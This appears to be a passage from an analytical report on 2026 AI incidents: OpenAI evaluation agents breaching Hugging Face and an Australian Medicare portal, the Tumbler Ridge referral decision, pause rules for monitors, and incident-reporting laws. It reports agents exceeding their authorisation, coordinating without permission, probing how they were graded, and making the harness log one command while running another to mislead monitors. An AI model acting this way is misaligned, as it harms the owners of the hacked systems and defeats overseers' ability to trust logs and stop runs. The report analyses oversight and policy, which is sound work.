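OpenAI discovered the link to Hugging Face on July 20, when its staff found Hugging Face credentials in files that the agents had stored in an outside account. They asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials and learned that it had already replaced two of them during its own investigation. Hugging Face had also found the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server in its evidence. OpenAI publicly disclosed its role on July 21.

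Stopping the research model everywhere took longer. OpenAI blocked all new ExploitGym runs on July 20, and by July 23 its teams reported that they had shut down every workload using that family of models. But on July 29, they found another version and shut it down.

### Where the accounts differ

OpenAI says the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions online, but METR concludes that they were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked. The agents had already found a way to calculate the hidden text without solving the task, but they wrongly believed that a grader would read their transcripts and disqualify them. The difference matters because a monitor that searched only for stolen answers could miss agents studying how the harness scores them.

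The accounts also differ on whether agents altered their own records. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. METR found false tool results in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, or roughly 7%. Agents had learned to make the harness record one command while it ran another. The cases METR found were small experiments, and the agents' preparations remained visible in the transcripts. OpenAI and METR may be describing different logs, but a monitor that relies on recorded tool results should be able to check them.

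The transcripts were so long that METR's investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to do much of the reading, which weakens their findings. METR reports that the model made errors and often adopted the attacking agents' point of view, and could not rule out that it had deliberately misled the investigators.

OpenAI's report calls the attack the first known case in which a group of AI agents acted offensively without authorisation. Less than two weeks later, Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German wiki site earlier in the year. OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters published the story. Unnamed employees told Reuters they had known about the wiki for weeks.

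### The new rules for stopping a run

OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. It has since extended its monitoring of models' reasoning to training and evaluation runs, and aims to cover every workload in which a model has tools. It also set new rules for what happens after an alert. The table shows these rules as they stood in August 2026.

| Stage | Rule | Status |
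|---|---|---|
| Notification | The system notifies security and research staff within 30 minutes after a monitor surfaces concerning activity | A goal |
| Page | The most severe alerts, such as a breach of a critical security boundary, page staff at any hour, and those staff may end the experiment | In use |
| Pause | If the safety, security and research teams cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity | In use |
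| No reply | The system ends an evaluation if the people it paged do not respond within a short time | In development |
| Halt by type | Staff can find and stop all runs of a given workload, agent or evaluation | In development |

The two half-hour periods can be consecutive, so a run could continue for an hour after a monitor flags something, plus the time the monitor takes to read the transcript. That would still be a great improvement. If staff had applied the pause rule when the July 19 alert arrived, they would have stopped the runs by 12:33, more than two hours before agents read the stored secrets.

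The rule would probably have changed the June 27 decision as well. Responders had confirmed that the port sweep was real, so they couldn't have called the alert false. Under the new rule, finding the cause of an alert is not enough reason to let a run continue.

This works only if the alert is severe enough to page someone. OpenAI is still writing its severity levels. It plans to include unauthorised coordination between agents and attempts to get around boundaries, both of which responders saw on June 27. Alerts can still be rated too low to page anyone, as in the October cases in which coding agents weakened their monitoring.

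The pause rule also wouldn't have prevented the July 7 mistake, because OpenAI had already stopped the activity and then restarted it too soon. OpenAI plans to specify who can approve a restart, and it now reviews each workload's network access, instructions and monitoring before restarting it. It has not published what evidence it would require for a restart. A sensible minimum would be an explanation of why the agents misbehaved and a small trial in which they no longer do.

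### What it costs to pause by default

Let *q* be the probability that an alert is real, *C* the cost of a pause and *L* the loss that the pause would prevent. Pausing is worthwhile if

*q* > *C* / *L*.

Suppose a pause costs $50,000 and prevents a $10 million loss when the alert is real. Pausing then saves money on average if more than 0.5% of such alerts are real, so the policy could be right even if 99 alerts in 100 were false.

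For many evaluations, *C* is small. In the earlier example of 20,000 rollouts at about $16 each, ending 500 of them halfway through would waste about $4,000, and checkpoints could save much of that. Large training runs are more expensive to interrupt. Pausing a run on 10,000 chips for eight hours, at $3 per chip per hour, costs $240,000. With the same potential loss, at least 2.4% of alerts would have to be real to justify pausing.

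The total evaluation time lost also depends on how many false pages the monitor produces. Suppose a developer runs 1 million rollouts a day and the monitor wrongly pages staff for about 1 in 100,000 of them. Staff clear eight of the ten daily false pages within half an hour, but the other two each lead to an eight-hour pause. If a pause stops every evaluation and the two don't overlap, the developer loses two thirds of its evaluation time. If a pause stops only one of 20 equally large evaluations, the loss is about 3%. The tools for halting runs by type could therefore make it practical to pause by default.

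False alerts also affect the staff who handle them. People who get ten false pages a day will probably start to dismiss them quickly, as Axelsson feared would happen with intrusion alarms. The rule requires conclusive evidence, but the team that has to provide it may be tired and may want its experiment to continue. A developer could check for hasty dismissals by having someone outside the team review a sample of dismissed alerts.

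Pausing a safety test also delays what the developer would have learned from it. OpenAI kept ExploitGym switched off after the incident and did not automatically allow even lower-risk hacking tests to resume. Other developers have accepted similar delays. Anthropic, for example, temporarily paused some of its AI training, as Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune on September 1.

### Would the new monitor have raised the alarm in time?

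OpenAI claims its current monitor would have caught the first relevant activity and paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. If the breach began with the leak at 04:38 on July 11, the page would have come before 04:38 on July 10.

By then there was plenty for a monitor to detect. Agents had been using the internet for two days and had run a message board for a day and a half. METR found that they often stated openly in their reasoning that they were acting outside the task. Within three hours of the first message on the main board, 53 agents had posted there. If a monitor had an independent 10% chance of catching each of them, it would have had a 99.6% chance of catching at least one. With a 1% chance per agent, that figure would have been 41%. But most of the agents ran on the same model and used similar language, so a monitor that failed to recognise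 one might have missed them all.

The claim is therefore plausible, but it is weak evidence about how the monitor will perform next time. OpenAI says it used hindsight to improve detection of the kinds of behaviour seen in this incident, so testing the improved monitor on the same incident is like testing a model on its training data. OpenAI also gives no false positive rate, which matters because a monitor that paged staff about every hacking test would also have caught this incident.

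A page a day before the breach might also have come too late for others. On the morning of July 9, agents began running commands in a sandbox that a customer rented from Modal, a cloud computing company. Under OpenAI's claim, the page could have come as late as 20 hours after that.

To test the monitor fairly, OpenAI would have to freeze it and run it on incidents that its developers had not used to improve it. OpenAI would also have to run the monitor on several weeks of ordinary evaluations and report how many pages it produced each day. The test should include newer models, because the agents in July were very explicit in their reasoning, whereas GPT-6 Astra has much more control over what it writes in its reasoning. A monitor that would have caught the July attack might therefore miss a similar one by Astra.

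## Telling the police, victims and regulators: Tumbler Ridge, Medicare and the reporting laws

When a monitor finds something serious, the developer can close an account or stop a run, but the danger may lie outside its systems. The police may need to know about a user planning violence, and the owner of a hacked server needs to know how the intruder got in. In two cases that became public in 2026, OpenAI had such information for weeks or months before it told anyone outside the company.

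### The account that OpenAI banned in June 2025

On February 10, 2026, an attacker killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The victims were her mother and half-brother, five students and an educator, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT activity flagged internally 7 months before tragedy* (2026). The attacker also died, apparently by suicide. OpenAI then contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police because it had banned her ChatGPT account the previous June.

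Over several days that June, she had described scenes of gun violence to ChatGPT. The Decoder, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that about a dozen OpenAI employees discussed alerting the Canadian police and that management decided against it. OpenAI's policy was to refer a user to the police only if there was "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others", as quoted in CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026). OpenAI concluded that her conversations did not show such a risk.

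O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, described the process in a February 26 letter to Canada's minister for artificial intelligence. An automated system detected the account and sent it to human reviewers, who had to decide whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to tell the police. Reviewers can usually tell from the conversations alone whether a user has broken the rules, but to decide whether to tell the police, they have to predict what the person will do from text that may be fiction, fantasy or a plan.

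### From flagged messages to a case about a person

O'Leary does not explain how the automated system combines messages, but a rough calculation shows why a developer would judge accounts instead of single messages. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 harmless messages, and each of 800 million users sends 200 messages a month. It would wrongly flag about 2% of users, or 16 million people, at least once in a given month. If the system opens a case only after three flags in a month, and the errors are independent, reviewers would see only about 1,000 of these users.

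The errors won't be independent, because some harmless users write about violence all the time. If 1 user in 100,000 is a thriller writer whose requests regularly trigger the classifier, reviewers will also receive the accounts of 8,000 thriller writers. Reading each account's history should help, since a reviewer can see whether the same characters and plot continue from week to week or whether the user has started asking about a real school.

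This kind of review works only if the developer knows which accounts belong to the same person. OpenAI has a system for recognising banned users who come back, but Castanet's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* reports that the company discovered the attacker's second account only after the police had named her. A ban can make a dangerous user harder to monitor, because a new account has no earlier flags. This is a good reason to decide about a referral at the same time as the ban, while reviewers still have the user's whole history in front of them.

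### How the threshold changed

O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had revised its criteria "several months ago" with the help of experts in mental health, behaviour and law enforcement. Reviewers can now refer a user when there may be a risk of imminent violence, even if the user has not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. Specialists help with difficult cases. Under the new criteria, OpenAI would refer the account it banned in June 2025.

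If "several months" is accurate, OpenAI loosened its criteria before the attack and could have reported this account to the police in time by applying the new criteria to accounts it had already banned for violent activity. O'Leary describes what OpenAI would do if it discovered the account today but does not mention a review of old cases. Such a review would take less work than monitoring live traffic because OpenAI has already identified the accounts.

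The word "imminent" remains in the policy. The attack came more than seven months after the ban, so a reviewer who applied the old rule correctly in June 2025 might still have decided not to report the account to the police. An imminence test makes sense for deciding whether to call an emergency number, but it is less suitable for somebody who may become dangerous over the following year. In that case, a visit from a mental health worker might do more good than one from the police.

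OpenAI also promised the Canadian government that it would give the police a direct contact, better detect banned users who return, and regularly reassess the thresholds it uses to detect violent activity automatically.

### What a lower threshold would send to the police

*Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, by Edelson, a law firm critical of OpenAI, emphasises that some of the employees who reviewed the activity wanted to contact the police. This is a strong point against the old threshold, because a rule may be too strict if several people who have read the evidence think it led to the wrong decision.

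OpenAI argues for a high threshold on the grounds that unannounced police visits can distress young people and their families, and that referrals raise privacy concerns. Frequent referrals might also discourage people from mentioning violent thoughts to a chatbot that could have directed them to help. The weight of these objections depends on how many harmless people a lower threshold would affect.

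Suppose the automated system sends reviewers 200,000 accounts a year, and 50 of them belong to people who will attack someone. These numbers and the error rates in the table are invented, so only the pattern matters.

| Referral rule | Future attackers referred | Other people referred | Referrals per attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only if the user describes a specific plan | 10 | 200 | 21 |
| Also if the reviewer sees a serious risk without a plan | 35 | 4,000 | 115 |
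| Every reviewed account | 50 | 199,950 | 4,000 |

The second rule identifies 25 more attackers than the first, but it also refers 3,800 more harmless people to the police, or 152 for each additional attacker. The third rule, referring every account, identifies another 15 attackers and adds about 13,000 harmless people for each of them. If Canada had 3% of the users, its police would receive about two referrals a week under the second rule and 16 a day under the third. They could investigate two a week properly, but probably not 16 a day.

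The second rule looks better than the first on these numbers, but a referral does not always prevent an attack. If the police could prevent only one in ten, about 1,500 harmless people would be referred for each additional attack prevented. The result also depends on the number of attackers. With 5 among the 200,000 accounts instead of 50, the second rule would produce more than 1,100 referrals per attacker.

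Specialist review could improve the trade-off, as a second classifier does in a cascade. If specialists cleared 90% of the 4,000 harmless people and kept 30 of the 35 attackers, the police would receive 430 referrals, about 14 per attacker. That would be better than the strictest rule on both counts. It assumes that specialists can use text to distinguish the two groups, which is far from certain.

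A developer could replace most of these invented numbers with real ones by recording how many accounts it reviews, how many it refers and what the police find. O'Leary promised to work with the Canadian government on transparency about referrals. The developer still wouldn't learn about attackers it had missed unless they became known some other way, as happened here.

### An OpenAI agent in a Medicare portal

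In the second case, the victim did not know about the harm. On June 18, 2026, an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicine as part of an internal evaluation. It lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian agency, it turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament. The agent found a way to make the portal's server carry out instructions without an account or password. It read parts of the program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records or credentials.

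Nobody noticed the breach at the time. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI searched the records of billions of evaluation and training runs, and it found the breach only because of that search. The breach took place early on June 19 in Australian time, which the table uses for its dates.

| Date | Event | Days since the previous event |
|---|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent gets into the portal | |
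| August 12, at the latest | OpenAI's security team documents the breach | 54 |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs the portal | 29 |
| September 11 | Services Australia's staff see the email | 1 |
| September 15 | Services Australia confirms the weakness and takes the portal offline | 4 |
| September 19 | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the breach | 4 |
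| September 24 | The prime minister announces it | 5 |

OpenAI sent its email at 2:42 a.m. to an address meant for security tips from the public. Staff check that inbox once a day and saw the message almost 36 hours later. Services Australia then rated the impact as low, and the news took more than a week to reach Prime Minister Anthony Albanese. He blamed OpenAI for its delay but also wanted to know why government systems had not detected the breach themselves, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

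In September, the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, said that the agents' visits to three other government sites appeared normal and had involved only public information (Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*). By a parliamentary hearing on October 6, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data on at least five federal and state sites, some of it non-public.

At that hearing, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised. "Our response here was not good enough," he said, quoted in The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports his explanation that OpenAI delayed because it wanted to understand more of the facts before it told anyone. Kwon also agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered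 the breach without the email.

OpenAI's staff thought of the breach as a technical matter, so they wrote to their technical counterparts and did not contact ministers. Kwon said the company would now notify those affected at once, even if it did not fully understand what had happened. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that OpenAI has already told the government of New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours. Kwon credited the quick notice to new monitoring that raises an alarm during a test if a model uses the internet in a way it shouldn't.

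Early notices will contain more mistakes, but a mistaken notice to the owner of a server does little damage, because a security team only spends some hours checking its logs. A mistaken referral to the police can bring officers to a family's door. A developer can therefore reasonably warn possible victims of hacking on much weaker evidence than it would need to report a user. Waiting can also leave the victim exposed, as it did when the portal stayed online with the same weakness for 34 days after OpenAI had documented it.

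OpenAI has informed more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents. Information Age reports that the search for old breaches covers about 50 petabytes of data, uses around 7,000 processors and costs more than $500,000 a day.

### What the reporting laws require

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, has been in force since January 1, 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and requires them to report any "critical safety incident". The law recognises four kinds:

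- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk becomes reality and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

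A catastrophic risk is a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model that gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's or user's control.

New York's RAISE Act uses the same definitions and takes effect on January 1, 2027. The governor signed the final text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, in March 2026. The main difference is the reporting deadline. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), developers have 72 hours to report an incident in New York and 15 days in California.

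The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning the most capable ones, to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office (European Commission, 2025). The EU's voluntary code of practice adds the details, and developers who don't follow it must show in some other way that they comply with the law. The Commission began enforcement on August 2, 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

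| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts | The four kinds of critical safety incident | The same four kinds | Serious incidents, such as serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
| Normal deadline | 15 days after the developer discovers the incident | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or has enough facts for a reasonable belief | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |
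| Urgent deadline | 24 hours, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The same | The shortest of the normal deadlines |
| Recipient | The state's Office of Emergency Services; in urgent cases, an appropriate authority such as the police | A new office in the Department of Financial Services; in urgent cases, the same as in California | The AI Office |

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) gives the EU's deadlines. After the first report, the developer must send updates every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains that, for critical infrastructure, a developer must report an incident if it reasonably suspects that its model was responsible, even without proof.

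### The Medicare breach under each rule

OpenAI had documented the Medicare breach by August 12. The next table uses that date as the day of discovery and shows when a report would have been due under each of the three rules if the breach had counted as an incident.

| Rule | Report due by | Days from then to OpenAI's email | Would the rule have applied? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | August 27 | 14 | Almost certainly not |
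| RAISE Act | August 15 | 26 | No, because it was not yet in force |
| EU code | August 14 to 27 | 14 to 27 | Probably not |

SB 53 was in force, but the breach injured nobody and did far less than $1 billion in damage, so only the fourth kind of incident could fit. That kind requires a model to deceive its own developer. The agent got around Services Australia's controls, but nothing in the published account suggests that it tried to deceive OpenAI. The attack on Hugging Face would come closer to qualifying, since some agents there falsified tool results. The RAISE Act has a shorter deadline but the same definition, so it would not have changed the Medicare case even if it had been in force.

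The breach would not count as a serious disruption of critical infrastructure under the EU code, because the agent left the portal working and Services Australia later took it offline as a precaution. The code might cover a sufficiently serious intrusion on other grounds, but it is doubtful whether the reporting duty extends to an unreleased model that broke into a server in Australia.

Neither state law requires a developer to notify an organisation hacked by its model. California's authorities can pass a report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or state agencies, and New York's office may send one to other government bodies. Even if the report had been on time, Services Australia would have depended on officials in another country to pass on the warning.

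The deadlines also start only when the developer knows something, so none would have been running during the 54 days the breach went undetected. A developer that searches its old logs carefully therefore takes on reporting duties that it would avoid by never looking. New York's wording limits the delay that Kwon described, because the 72 hours start once the developer has enough facts for a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, so it can't postpone the report until it has finished investigating. California's law refers only to "discovering" an incident, which leaves more room for argument about when the deadline starts.

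These laws would not have required a referral in the Tumbler Ridge case either. SB 53 was not in force in June 2025. Its 24-hour rule refers to an imminent risk of death or serious injury, much like OpenAI's own threshold, but it covers only events that are already critical safety incidents. A user's messages about shooting people are not such an incident, so these laws leave the decision to call the police to the company.

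### Confidential reports and open cases

The public can't check whether developers have been filing reports, because both states exempt the reports from public records requests. California's legislature and governor can receive them, possibly with trade secrets removed (CalMatters, 2025). California will publish anonymised summaries from 2027 and New York from 2028. These will show roughly how often developers report, but not whether a particular company met its deadline.

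The penalties are small for companies of this size. OpenAI spends more than $1 million every two days on its search for old breaches. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's limit is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

Most of the public pressure on OpenAI in late 2026 was over the Tumbler Ridge shooting. The company faces multiple lawsuits over the attack (MobileSyrup's *Report details disturbing ways ChatGPT aided the Tumbler Ridge shooter* (2026)). In September, the Canadian government said new reporting on the attacker's conversations raised "serious questions" about OpenAI (Vennavally-Rao's *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (2026)). British Columbia's privacy commissioner ordered the company to produce documents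 about the case, and by October 30 OpenAI was challenging the order (The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026)).

Australia was considering whether the Medicare breach had broken its laws, and whether to make companies report AI-related security incidents. OpenAI told the parliamentary committee that it would welcome a reporting rule. But if Australia copied California's definition, the new law would not cover the Medicare breach, which prompted it. The law would have to include intrusions that injure nobody, and require the developer to tell the owner of the hacked system as well as a regulator.
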